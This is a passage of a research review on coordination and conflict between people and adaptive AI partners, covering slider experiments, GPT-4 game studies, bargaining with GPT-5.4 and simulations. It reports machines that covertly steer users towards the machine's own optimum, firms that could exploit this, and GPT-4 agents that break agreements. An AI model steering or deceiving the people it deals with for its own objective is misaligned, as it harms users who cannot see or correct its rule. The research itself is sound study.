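Play moved from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed to the human-led outcome at the fastest. At the slowest speed, participants' actions differed significantly from the human-led outcome but not from the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest speed the reverse was true. With 20 people, failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none, but the overall shift is clear. The shift favoured the person, whose cost in theory falls from 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.080 at the human-led outcome, while the machine's cost is the same at both.

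To see why speed matters, suppose the person is at −0.2 and tries moving to 0.2. If the machine stays at −0.2, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.224, so they go back. If the machine copies the move at once, the cost falls to 0.080, so they stay. A person facing the fast machine experiences its reaction as part of their own move, so they can choose as a leader would, even without knowing the machine is there.

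A quick partner leads if its actions are hard to undo, but follows if it keeps revising them. An agent that has started on the batches before the person looks gains the lead by being quick. In the slider game, speed makes the machine the follower because it can reverse any move immediately and without penalty.

Participants also seem to have adapted by trying a position, waiting for the cost to change, and judging the position by the result. If they had responded only to how their cost would change with m held fixed, the machine's speed would not have affected where play settled. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, simulated a person of this kind, who tests a small move in each direction, lets the machine react for ten steps and then compares the two costs. The simulated pairs moved from Nash to the human-led outcome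 as the machine sped up, much as the real ones did.

### When more information makes people worse off

The same 2024 paper reports new experiments with people, with five speeds, 25-second trials and versions in which one or both partners controlled two numbers instead of one. Thirty people played each version. In the main version, where each partner controlled two numbers, the person's settings were about −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and +0.25 at the human-led outcome. Participants who saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle, ended near the Nash equilibrium when α was 0.001, near zero when it was 0.01 and near the human-led outcome when it was 0.1.

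The machine did best at the middle speed, where play settled close to the machine's optimum. This is partly because the researchers had placed that optimum halfway between the two equilibria. Still, a company that tuned only its product's speed, and kept whichever setting served it best, could reach such a point without modeling its users.

A separate group of 30 saw a map of costs around the cursor, a seven-by-seven grid of dots, with lighter dots marking lower costs. Play again moved towards the human-led outcome as the machine sped up, but participants generally ended closer to the Nash equilibrium than those who saw only the circle. At the middle speed, the person's cost went up.

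When the map appeared, it showed the correct costs for the machine's current action. But a machine that adapted quickly had already changed m by the time the person reached a light dot, so the dot's colour was no longer correct. Someone who follows the map therefore acts as if the machine's action will stay fixed, which leads to the Nash equilibrium. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when they could not anticipate the machine's responses, and on the colour under the cursor when the machine was fast.

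The machine may also have adapted more slowly with the map than with the circle. The program recorded play 60 times a second with the circle and 24 times a second with the map. If the machine updated once per recording, then at α = 0.01 it covered half the distance to its best reply in 1.1 seconds with the circle and 2.9 seconds with the map. Slower adaptation would itself move play towards Nash, so the display may not have caused all of the shift.

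### Estimating how the person responds

In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine followed a response rule, m = Lh plus a constant, and updated the slope L by estimating how the person reacted to m. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs that differed only in the constant. If the change in the constant raises m by 0.10 and the person's position h falls by 0.02, the machine estimates that the person moves −0.2 for each unit of m. It then adopts the best slope against a partner who reacts that way and repeats the procedure, for ten rounds in all.

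Theory predicts that the slope will rise from L = 1, the copying rule, to 1.17 after one round and eventually to about 1.35. At that point, each partner's belief about the other's reactions is correct, and each responds optimally given that belief. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

The machine's estimates did not differ significantly from the theoretical values. Its slope moved towards the predicted one by a statistically significant amount, but the accompanying change in the partners' actions was not significant. The person's cost fell and the machine's rose. According to the formulas, the person's cost should fall from 0.080 to 0.060 and the machine's should rise from 0.020 to 0.043.

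So the machine estimated its partner accurately, gave the best reply to that estimate and still ended up worse off. It accounted for how the person responds to m, but not for how its own rule changes that response. With a steeper slope, m rises faster towards the person's preferred 0.7 as they move right, which gives them a reason to move further right. An agent that predicts its user well may therefore gain nothing by doing so, or even lose.

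### Steering the person with a response rule

The third algorithm adjusted L without estimating the person's reaction. The machine again followed m = Lh, but used one value of L in the first trial of each pair and a slightly different value in the second. It then compared its costs in the two trials and moved L in the direction that had given the lower cost. This is called policy gradient descent because the machine adjusts its policy, the rule that gives an m for every h, instead of adjusting m directly.

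The slope that serves the machine best is 5/11. If we substitute m = (5/11)h into the person's formula, the terms in h cancel and the cost becomes approximately

0.096 + 0.397h².

The person's cost is lowest at h = 0 and rises in both directions, so a person who tries every position will settle there. The machine's rule then sets m to 0 as well, which puts the machine at its optimum, with a cost of 0.

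Holding m fixed at 0 would not have worked, because the person would have moved left to −0.13, lowering their own cost to 0.087 and raising the machine's to 0.018. Under the rule, moving left also pulls m down, away from the value the person prefers, which removes the gain from moving.

Game theorists call the outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to a rule for responding to whatever the follower does, rather than to an action as in an ordinary Stackelberg game. A user who promises a provider a fixed share of the output's value is also this kind of leader. The provider knows the terms, whereas the participants in this experiment could discover the machine's rule only through its effect on the bar.

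Over ten rounds, the participants' actions moved significantly away from the human-led outcome towards the machine's optimum, and the machine's final costs were not significantly different from zero. The final slopes still differed from 5/11 (about 0.45), possibly because ten rounds were too few. In an idealised calculation with the experiment's settings, the slope reaches only about 0.47 by the last round, although the person's predicted position is already within 0.01 of zero.

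Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting slope and with nine different locations for the machine's optimum, and play moved to the machine's optimum each time. They also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic costs (built from powers other than squares) and again found the predicted shifts. The steering therefore doesn't depend on the formulas above, although all the costs were smooth and had only one or two inputs.

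Whether the steering machine harmed the person depends on the comparison. The person's cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096 relative to the human-led outcome, where the third experiment began, but falls by a third relative to the Nash outcome. The steering machine therefore leaves people better off than a machine that never adapts does, but worse off than one that copies them.

### Could the person resist?

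The participants responded optimally to the costs they perceived, and the machine relied on this. If one of them had held h at 0.2 whatever happened to the bar, the machine's cost would have been 0.04 × (½L² − L + 1), which is lowest at L = 1. The machine's algorithm would then have brought it back to copying, and the person's cost would have returned to 0.080.

Resisting gives the person a higher cost at first. If the slope is already 5/11, staying at 0.2 gives a cost of 0.112, compared with 0.096 for moving to 0. The person would have to accept the higher cost until the machine adapted, and nothing on the screen indicated that it would. Participants had little reason to try, since they were told to keep the bar as short as possible throughout and earned the same $2 whatever they did.

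Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that a person who reasoned about policies could reduce the machine's advantage, but the machine could then reason at a higher level, and so on without end. They didn't observe this escalation, perhaps because neither the people nor the machines had the computing resources for it. The sessions also lasted under 15 minutes, which gave people little time to discover that stubbornness might benefit them.

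### The same method in the person's service

The experiments described so far gave the machine a rival objective. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, instead used response rules to help the person. As in an assistance game, the partners shared a cost that only the person could see, and the machine had to find the minimum of that cost from actions alone.

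The machine kept estimates of the best h and the best m and tested them in pairs of 10-second trials. In one trial, it held m at the estimated value, and the person's position became the new estimate of the best h. In the other, it changed m one for one with the person's movement away from the estimated h, and the value m reached became the new estimate of the best m.

The cost in this experiment was ½h² + ½m², so the true optimum was h = m = 0. Suppose the machine guesses 0 for h and 0.64 for m. When it holds m still, the person stays at 0. When m moves with the person, so that m = 0.64 + h, the person's best position is −0.32, which brings m down to 0.32. They accept a worse h because it pulls m towards the value they prefer. The machine's next guess for m is 0.32, then 0.16, and so on.

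This works because, once the machine's guess is right, the person has no reason to move away from their own optimum, whatever the slope. Only the person's optimum has this property. In the earlier game, the slope had to be exactly 5/11 to keep the person at the machine's optimum.

Eighty people played this version for ten rounds, with ten people assigned to each of eight wrong starting guesses. The machine's estimates moved quickly to the optimum and closely followed the simulations. Another 60 people played three versions with two numbers on one or both sides, 20 people per version, and the estimates converged there too. Participants who repeatedly failed attention checks could not continue, so the results describe people who understood the task and persisted with it.

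The costs from the earlier game allow the most direct comparison of the two uses. The right-hand outcome below comes from a calculation in which the error shrinks by nearly half each round. Isa and colleagues mention pilot experiments in which their algorithm converged with those costs, but they don't report the data.

| | Steering machine | Helping machine |
|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | Person's actions and its own cost | Person's actions |
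| Purpose of changing the slope | To find the rule that lowers its own cost | To find out which m the person prefers |
| Where play ends | h = 0, m = 0 | h = 0.1, m = 0.7 |
| Person's cost | 0.096 | 0 |
| Machine's cost | 0 | 0.185 |

With either machine, the person moves until the display looks best and then stops. The display doesn't show how much better it could look if the machine used a different rule, so a satisfied participant can't infer that the machine is helping. An outsider who knew the person's cost function could tell the two machines apart by checking whether any other m would lower the person's cost. A user without that knowledge would have to inspect the algorithm or trust whoever chose it.

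Neither machine estimates the person's cost function. Other designs do, such as the robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, whose estimates for one representative participant settled in about 20 seconds. Skipping this step makes the helping machine useful when the cost is something like walking effort, which an exoskeleton can't easily measure. It also means a company could steer its users without collecting anything that looks like a record of their preferences.

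Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, proved that a helper of this kind converges for a much wider class of costs. The cost must be smooth, and it must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out flat places where the person might stop short of the best result. Isa's (2026) poster on *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* adds a condition on the directions in which the helper can respond. It gives the guarantee as

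E[f(zₖ) − f\*] ≤ ρᵏ(f(z₀) − f\*) + ε.

Here f(zₖ) is the cost after k rounds, f\* is the lowest possible cost and ρ is a number below 1, so the expected gap between the two costs shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The remainder ε is zero if the partner adjusts precisely and positive if the partner adjusts with some randomness, as people do. The helper learns slowly if it responds weakly, but a strong response amplifies the randomness.

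The helper can therefore learn the person's objective without asking questions. A machine with a rival objective would have no reason to use this algorithm, so its developer decides whether it does.

### Convergence without agreement

In all these experiments, play converged, meaning that the partners' actions settled near a predictable point. Play between two people can also converge, even on an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have chosen together. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had pairs of people play physical versions of games including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating although both would do better if both cooperated. The pairs mostly reached Nash equilibria, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that neither player cooperates. When one person played both roles, one with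 each hand, they found the cooperative solution.

Chasnov and colleagues also observe that only one of the equilibria their participants reached in the three experiments is Pareto-optimal, which means that no change could make one partner better off without making the other worse off. That equilibrium is the machine's optimum, the best possible outcome for the machine.

The game does contain compromises. At h = 0.07 and m = 0.25, the person's cost is 0.043 and the machine's is 0.019, both lower than at the Nash equilibrium or the human-led outcome. The machine could hold the person there by following the response rule m = 0.25 + 0.6(h − 0.07), under which the person's cost is lowest at h = 0.07. The technique that steers people to the machine's optimum could therefore steer them to a compromise, but the machine would need some information about the person's costs to find one, and somebody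 would have to decide which compromise is fair.

None of the participants had a say in that decision. They couldn't see the machine's action, learn its objective or send it a message, and the researchers had told them what to minimise. Isa and colleagues call this assigned objective a key limitation of their experiment, because outside the laboratory what a person is trying to minimise is usually unknown and may not follow a fixed formula. If the user and the machine could talk, the user might ask why the machine kept pulling one way, or demand a different rule. The machine might also mislead the user about its rule, which it could not do through the bar and the slider.

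The slider game is also more forgiving than the choice between the weekend and the batches. Losses change gradually, so a pair that narrowly misses the equilibrium loses only a little and can work its way back. In the 10/7 game, no series of small improvements leads from one plan to the other. The experiments with continuous adaptation are therefore much better evidence about which partner's objective wins than about whether partners who must choose a plan will choose the same one.

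## Experiments with people and AI partners in games of discrete choice

A person choosing between the weekend and the batches can't adjust gradually, as players can in the slider game, and has to guess the partner's next choice from earlier ones. These experiments now use language models as partners, and nobody writes their strategies in advance.

### GPT-4 and the turn-taking program

In the 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* version of their study, Akata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the 10/7 game for ten rounds against several partners. The prompt described the payoffs in words, called the two options J and F, and listed the results of earlier rounds. GPT-4 replied with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing before choosing.

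One partner was a short program that took turns, as pairs of people often do in this game. It chose GPT-4's favourite in round 1 and the other option in round 2, and kept alternating regardless of what GPT-4 chose. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched the program in five and earned 50 points. Following the pattern would have earned it 85.

GPT-4 still matched in half the rounds when Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, the letters and the currency, and when they tried cover stories about a cooking competition and a joint project. When they gradually shifted the payoffs until the other option became GPT-4's favourite, it switched to that option and stayed with it, so it was responding to the payoffs. The researchers left out several smaller models because these picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time, regardless of the payoffs.

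GPT-4 did not take turns, even though it could predict the program's next move when asked. Its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when the researchers presented the same history as a game between two other players.

Yet GPT-4 gave way in six of the ten rounds against a program that always chose the option worth less to GPT-4. A player that counts how often its partner yields, but ignores when, would also insist against some partners and give way to others. In a single round of the 10/7 game, insisting is better if the partner yields more than 41% of the time. The turn-taking program yields half the time, so this player always insists against it, but learns to give way to a partner that never yields. This explanation fits GPT-4's choices, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

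### What insisting earns

The table gives a player's average points per round in the 10/7 game for three simple strategies. It assumes that two players who both take turns stay in step.

| Player's strategy | Partner always yields | Partner takes turns | Partner always insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always insist | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Take turns | 5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Always yield | 0 | 3.5 | 7 |

Insisting earns 5 more points a round than taking turns against a partner who always yields, but 3.5 fewer against either of the others. A player who had to use one of these two strategies for the whole game should therefore insist only if more than 41% of partners always yield.

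Akata and colleagues call GPT-4's stubbornness a flaw even by the standard of its own score, and this is true when its partner is the turn-taking program. But a person can adapt. Someone who notices that GPT-4 never changes its choice gets 7 points a round by yielding and only 3.5 by continuing to take turns. If the person yields, GPT-4 gets 10 points a round. Stubbornness that looks like poor coordination with a fixed program can therefore produce a high score with people, depending on how long they hold out.

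### GPT-4 with 195 people

Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people through Prolific. Each played ten rounds of the 10/7 game and ten of a prisoner's dilemma, and earned a small bonus for the points they scored. The researchers told them their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4, in one of two versions.

The plain version chose its move directly, while the other had to predict the person's move first, which Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought prompting. This prompt had led GPT-4 to start alternating in round 5 against the turn-taking program. GPT-4 therefore matched the program's choice in eight rounds instead of five, which is worth 71 points instead of 50 under the game's payoffs.

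People also did better with the version that predicted first. In the 10/7 game, their scores were higher (standardised regression coefficient 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15) and the pairs matched more often (coefficient 0.33, 0.15 to 0.51). The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but these coefficients don't measure how many more rounds the pairs matched. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation was slightly higher with this version, but there was no detectable difference in people's scores. Participants were also more likely to think this version was human.

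The two versions had the same stated payoffs and differed only in the extra step, so part of the apparent effect of a conflict of interest was due to how the model chose. The conflict still mattered, because a model with no preferred option would have had nothing to stick to.

The experiment differs from ordinary use in two ways. Participants didn't know whether they were playing with a machine, whereas users of commercial agents usually know. GPT-4's points also had no value to anyone, so a participant who yielded was not helping a company or another person.

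### Predicting people by norms

Making a prediction first helps only if the prediction is good, and people are harder to predict than a program that alternates. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well language models predict people's choices in games. They compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with aligned models, which are the same models after further training to give answers that people approve of. Commercial assistants are aligned models in this sense.

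The comparison covered 120 pairs of models and 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, including decisions by the 195 participants in Akata and colleagues' study. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. They measured how closely these probabilities matched people's actual choices.

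The base model predicted better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including 81 of 94 across the two repeated games from Akata and colleagues' experiment. In games played only once, aligned models predicted better about four times as often as base models, and their predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium. Aligned models also predicted better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history.

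Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment leads a model to predict the behaviour people endorse, and that these predictions fail once people start to reciprocate or retaliate. In the database case, an aligned agent might predict that a user who has yielded twice will yield again when it is fair to do so, and be wrong because the user is now annoyed. The study measured predictions, not play, so it doesn't show how many matches such errors would prevent. It does suggest that prompting a model to predict its partner could help less in a long quarrel than in a short game.

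### How far the GPT-4 result reaches

Akata and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 was released. OpenAI has replaced the model several times since, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still uses the paper's finding to show how language models behave in coordination games.

Later models may behave differently. When two copies of GPT-4o played a battle of the sexes in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), they went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes the 10/7 game in its comparison of models, and its title suggests that one model's cooperativeness should not be taken as typical of the rest. Neither study involves human partners.

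Many current models also reason at length before answering, whereas GPT-4 had to reply with one letter. While reasoning, they might predict the partner's move without being asked to. But a model that predicts well could also use that ability to estimate how long the partner will hold out before giving in. The GPT-4 experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise turn-taking without joining in, but it is weak evidence of how often current agents would do so.

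### How people treat a machine that gives way

People may treat a machine differently from another human, which also affects whether a pair matches. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk play single rounds with either a person or an AI agent, and told them which kind of partner they had. The AI agent copied choices people had made in the same game, and participants learned that its developers wanted it to reason much as humans do.

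In this version of Chicken, each player got 70 points if both gave way and nothing if neither did. If only one gave way, that player got 20 and the other got 100. In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 each and taking 100, which left the first player with nothing. In the stag hunt, each player got 100 if both took the risk of cooperating, and a player who didn't cooperate got 50 whatever the other did.

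The table shows how many participants expected the partner to cooperate and how many cooperated themselves. In Chicken, cooperating means giving way.

| Game | Expected cooperation from a person / an AI | Cooperated with a person / an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Trust, first player | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
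| Stag hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, with no statistically significant differences. They cooperated less with the AI only where they could gain at its expense. The gap was largest among second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated. First players could not gain at their partner's expense and treated both kinds of partner alike.

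Chicken is the closest of these games to a choice about who gives way. Among participants who expected their partner to give way, 73% gave way to a person and 57% to an AI. If the AI gave way as often as people did to each other, the chance of a collision would be 14%, compared with 9% between two people. The person's average payoff would rise slightly, from 59 to 61, while the average payoff to the AI, or to whoever it represents, would fall from 59 to about 50.

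The evidence from Chicken is weaker than that from the Trust game. The difference of 13 percentage points was significant in a one-tailed test, but more participants gave way in later experiments with 214 more people and different descriptions of the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Trust game result held under both new descriptions.

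In another game, participants decided how to treat a partner who had just taken a risk for their benefit. Of those playing with a person, 43% reciprocated, compared with 22% of those playing with an AI. Participants who took advantage of an AI also reported less guilt than those who took advantage of a person.

The same attitude would have different effects in the 10/7 game. Insisting against a partner who gives way produces a match there, and both players do better than if both had deferred, whereas in Chicken it leaves that partner 50 points worse off. People who readily take advantage of a machine should therefore coordinate well with an agent that always yields, and get their favourite every time. They should do worse with an agent that takes turns, because they may refuse to yield when its turn comes. These are predictions from the results of Karpus and colleagues, who didn't test a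 battle of the sexes.

An agent that yields to every user is easy to coordinate with but also easy to exploit. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicising a machine's benevolence could make exploitation more common, and that machines which learn from their dealings with people might become less cooperative as a result.

### Talk, promises and personas

Before language models could hold a conversation, researchers were testing whether conversation could help people and machines cooperate. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues paired people with algorithms in repeated games and let the algorithms send ready-made messages. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, raising it to the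 level found between pairs of people. Karpus and colleagues add that the people had to believe their partner was human.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tried to remove that condition. Their 1,152 participants, all students in China, played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before each round, the two partners each sent two free-form messages. In half of the experiment, participants knew whether their partners were people or machines.

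The AI partners were GPT-4 agents, each prompted with one of three personas. The selfish agent considered only its own payoff, and the cooperative agent aimed to help its partner. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own. Each persona is partly a disposition and partly an objective, since it sets how much weight the agent should give its partner's payoff.

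Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from participants as other people did. Participants cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents, and also with the cooperative agents, which cooperated almost every time. As in the Trust game, people could gain at the expense of a partner they could rely on to cooperate.

The messages usually ended in an agreement to cooperate, which neither side had to keep. The next table shows how often each side broke it.

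| Partner | Agreements broken by participants | Agreements broken by partner |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 57% | 10% |
| Cooperative agent | 68% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 79% | 72% |

People broke their word more often even with the fair agents than with one another. Overall cooperation was still about equal, partly because participants reached more agreements with the fair agents.

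Wang and colleagues suggest that occasional broken promises make an agent more effective. Their fitted curve gives only modest support for this. On the curve, the human cooperation rate is 32% when agents never break a promise and peaks at about 37% when they break roughly 18% of their promises. The agents that broke some promises also had a different persona, and so wrote different messages. To isolate the effect of broken promises, an experiment would have to vary how often agents break them while keeping the persona fixed.

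Anwar and Georgalos ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 participants and GPT-5.2. A single chat beforehand raised cooperation with the model from 49% to 84%, and participants who could chat before every round cooperated no less with it than with a person.

The prisoner's dilemma tests trust and exploitation more than coordination, because each player gains by breaking an agreement. In the 10/7 game, a player whose promise is believed does best by keeping it. The difficulty is agreeing on whose favourite to choose, and a promise to "cooperate" doesn't settle that.

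### Bargaining over who gets more

Bargaining experiments come closer to that difficulty because both sides want an agreement but disagree about its terms. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran a bargaining experiment with 78 participants at the University of Osaka in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 as the AI partner. It is one of the few experiments to pair people with a recent model whose stated payoffs conflict with theirs.

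Two players divided 100 points in up to three stages. The first player made an offer, and the second could accept it or make a counteroffer. The first player could then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. With each new stage, the first player's points fell to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing.

Suppose both players care only about their own points. In the third stage the first player could claim all 100, which after two reductions are worth 36. The second player therefore has to offer 60 in the second stage, which is also worth 36 to the first player. That leaves 40, which is worth 16 to the second player. The first player can foresee this, so an opening offer of 16 is enough.

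On average, people offered 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 openings with a person, but in only 9 of 130 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 itself opened with an offer of 40 in 128 of 130 cases.

People were less generous towards the machine, but this did not lead to more failed negotiations. About 88% of negotiations between people ended with the first offer, compared with 85% of those with GPT-5.4, and the time taken to reach agreement did not differ significantly. Negotiations broke down in 11 of 130 cases between people and in 5 of 260 with GPT-5.4. Because breakdowns were few and each participant played ten rounds, these counts don't establish that the model was better at avoiding them. The results do show that people and a recent model can usually settle a conflict when a compromise is available and delay leaves both worse off.

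GPT-5.4 didn't always maximise its points. It refused about a sixth of the offers below 50, then made counteroffers that gave the person an average of 58. The remaining 42 would be worth about 17 to the model after the discount, and in every case the offer it refused was worth more than its counteroffer could bring. A person who does this may be punishing an unfair offer, but the model's refusals could equally reflect a learned habit or a failure to apply the discount. Whatever the reason, the points in the prompt did not fully describe its objective.

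In a further version, the AI's points could become another participant's pay. People then accepted 97.6% of GPT-5.4's offers below 50, compared with 86.0% when its points benefited nobody. Their own opening offers hardly changed, averaging 38.3. Fu and colleagues had told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so participants had to infer that their decisions could affect someone else's pay. The result suggests that people concede more readily to an agent if they think a person benefits from its earnings. A firm whose agent bargains with customers could exploit this by mentioning whom the agent represents.

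### Failures that also occur with a shared goal

A person and an AI can also get in each other's way when they share a goal. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked both partners to aim for the highest possible team score. The 287 participants and their AI partners clicked on moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each target could be caught only once, so the partners wasted effort when they chased the same one. At most 5 targets were available at a time in one condition and 15 in the other.

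The researchers wrote five versions of the AI player, all based on one planning algorithm. One ignored what the person was doing and went for the best targets. Another, called Omit, did almost the same but skipped any target that the person had clicked or would catch on the way. The other three built on Omit, for example by staying in the half of the field away from the person or by taking the least valuable targets.

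Each participant played with two of the five versions and said which they preferred. The version that ignored them won only 20% of its comparisons with few targets and 23% with many, while Omit won 65% and 62%. Omit's consideration for people did little harm to the team's score. With few targets, the version that ignored people had the highest team score, and Omit was close behind. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

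People preferred AI partners whose score was close to their own, but neither their own score nor the AI's predicted which partner they preferred. When targets were scarce, they also disliked having the AI take a target they were pursuing, even though the target still counted for the team and they received $5 regardless of the result. Participants shared a goal with the AI but also cared about who did what, so their real objective included more than the team score.

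Omit also shows how easily software can avoid some clashes. When a person clicks a target, the AI detects the choice and plans around it, much as an agent in the database case can read a booking in the calendar. The person can therefore lead without announcing anything. This works because a click is easy to observe and the AI's objective gives it no reason to choose that particular target. An agent with a rival objective could use the same information to reach the target first.

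Current models may have difficulty with shared goals too. In a November press release, Skillprint (2026), which sells a platform for such evaluations, claims that human teams won 84% of their games in a cooperative platform game, while teams of AI models won 14%. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A virtual rope connected the players, so success also depended on timing their movements. All-human teams played only 25 games, and the release gives no win rate for teams that mixed people and AI.

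Akata and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of games with and without a conflict of interest when models play each other. In games where both players like the same outcome best, GPT-4 earned 99% of the points it could have earned under ideal conditions. In the family that includes the 10/7 game, it earned 80%, but the ideal there is getting one's own favourite outcome in every round. Players who took perfect turns in the 10/7 game would each earn only 85% of that ideal, so most of the gap between 99% and 80% would remain even with perfect coordination.

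Participants were about as willing to take a risk on an AI as on a person in the stag hunt, where both players could gain by cooperating, but they were less willing to give way to an AI in Chicken, where only one player could have the larger payoff. Their reluctance therefore seems to come from the conflict and not from a general distrust of machines. However, the games also differ in what players get when neither cooperates, which is 50 each in the stag hunt and nothing in Chicken.

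A cleaner test would repeat Crawford and colleagues' experiment with an AI partner, once with equal payoffs and once with slightly unequal ones. If pairs failed to match in the equal version, the cause would be unfamiliarity or the model's habits. Any further drop in matches in the unequal version would measure the effect of the conflict. The experimenters could also tell some participants that the AI's points go to a person, and prompt the model to predict the person's choice before making its own, to see which change restores more of the lost matches.

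## Simulations of AI agents with differing preferences

In a simulation, researchers choose the disposition of both partners, so they can pair any two dispositions and run thousands of games cheaply. But every player is a program, so a simulated person is only as realistic as the rules researchers wrote for it. A game between two language models involves no people who could get annoyed, feel guilty or earn money.

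### Simulated people who expect to lead

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate people with prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and overweight small probabilities. An outcome o above the reference point r is worth (o − r)^0.88, and one below it is worth −2.25(r − o)^0.88, so a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. In these simulations, the reference point is a running average of either the player's own payoffs or the partner's, or the payoff the player expects.

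In this version of the battle of the sexes, when the players' choices match, the player who prefers that outcome gets 3 and the other gets 2. The simulations use three kinds of player. The "AI" agent estimates the value of each action, updates its estimates after each round and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The "learning human" also learns from experience, but applies prospect theory to its estimates before choosing. The "aware human" knows all the payoffs from the start and never learns.

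The aware human works out the partner's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action that would turn out best. It expects the partner to go along with either choice, so insisting would give it 3 and yielding would give it 2. It therefore always insists, as a leader would. Two aware humans never matched in runs of 50,000 rounds, and both earned nothing. When an aware human met a learner without memory of earlier rounds, the human got its favourite outcome, because the learner found that yielding earned it 2 instead of 0.

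Waldner and colleagues attribute the deadlock to aware humans playing best responses, which leaves them no reason to change. But the best response to a partner who is insisting is to yield. Aware humans instead respond to the reply they predict, and never check whether the prediction came true. Loss aversion plays no part, since anyone who prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 2 and reasons this way would insist.

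The same reasoning, which assumes that others will follow, works when the partners agree on the best outcome. In the stag hunt, the aware human expects a payoff of 3 from the stag and 1 from the hare, so two aware humans always hunted the stag, while two AI agents without memory ended up hunting the hare. In Chicken, where the players' objectives conflict, two aware humans both refused to give way and crashed in every round.

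### Simulated people who learn

The learning humans did poorly in the battle of the sexes. When their reference point was a running average and they had no memory of earlier rounds, they gave way to an insistent learner about 90% of the time. Insisting the rest of the time earned them nothing, and it lowered their own average from 2 to 1.8 and their partner's from 3 to 2.7.

Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the difference between two payoffs seems smaller when both are far above the reference point. A smaller difference doesn't by itself change which option looks better, but it may matter here because the program picks almost at random when two options differ in value by less than 0.1. If a fifth of the decisions were this close, that rule alone would produce roughly the observed 10%.

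When the learners could see the last two rounds, some pairs ended with each player choosing each option half the time. This could mean perfect turn-taking, which would give each player 2.5 a round, or two players choosing independently at random, which would give 1.25. The reported frequencies fit both explanations because they describe each player separately. The result also depended on which player came first in the program. With the learning human first, a pair might mix the two options evenly, while the same two types in reverse order settled on one.

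Waldner and colleagues offer their model as an early framework for analysis, and state that it isn't meant to predict how people and AI systems behave together. It shows what follows from certain dispositions, but not whether people have them.

### Which dispositions fit together

The deadlock between two insisters is an example of a general pattern. As before, a is the payoff from one's own favourite, b is the payoff from the partner's favourite, and d is the solo payoff. The table gives averages over many rounds.

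| First and second player | Match rate | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insister and yielder | 100% | a | b |
| Insister and insister | 0% | d | d |
| Yielder and yielder | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Insister and turn-taker | 50% | (a + d)/2 | (b + d)/2 |
| Yielder and turn-taker | 50% | b/2 | a/2 |
| Two turn-takers, in step | 100% | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 |
| Two turn-takers, out of step | 0% | d/2 | d/2 |

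Two turn-takers coordinate only when one insists while the other yields. If they start out of step, both insist in one round and both yield in the next, so they fail in every round even though turn-taking is the fairest disposition. A turn-taker therefore needs a way to recover from a bad start, such as choosing at random until the two first coordinate.

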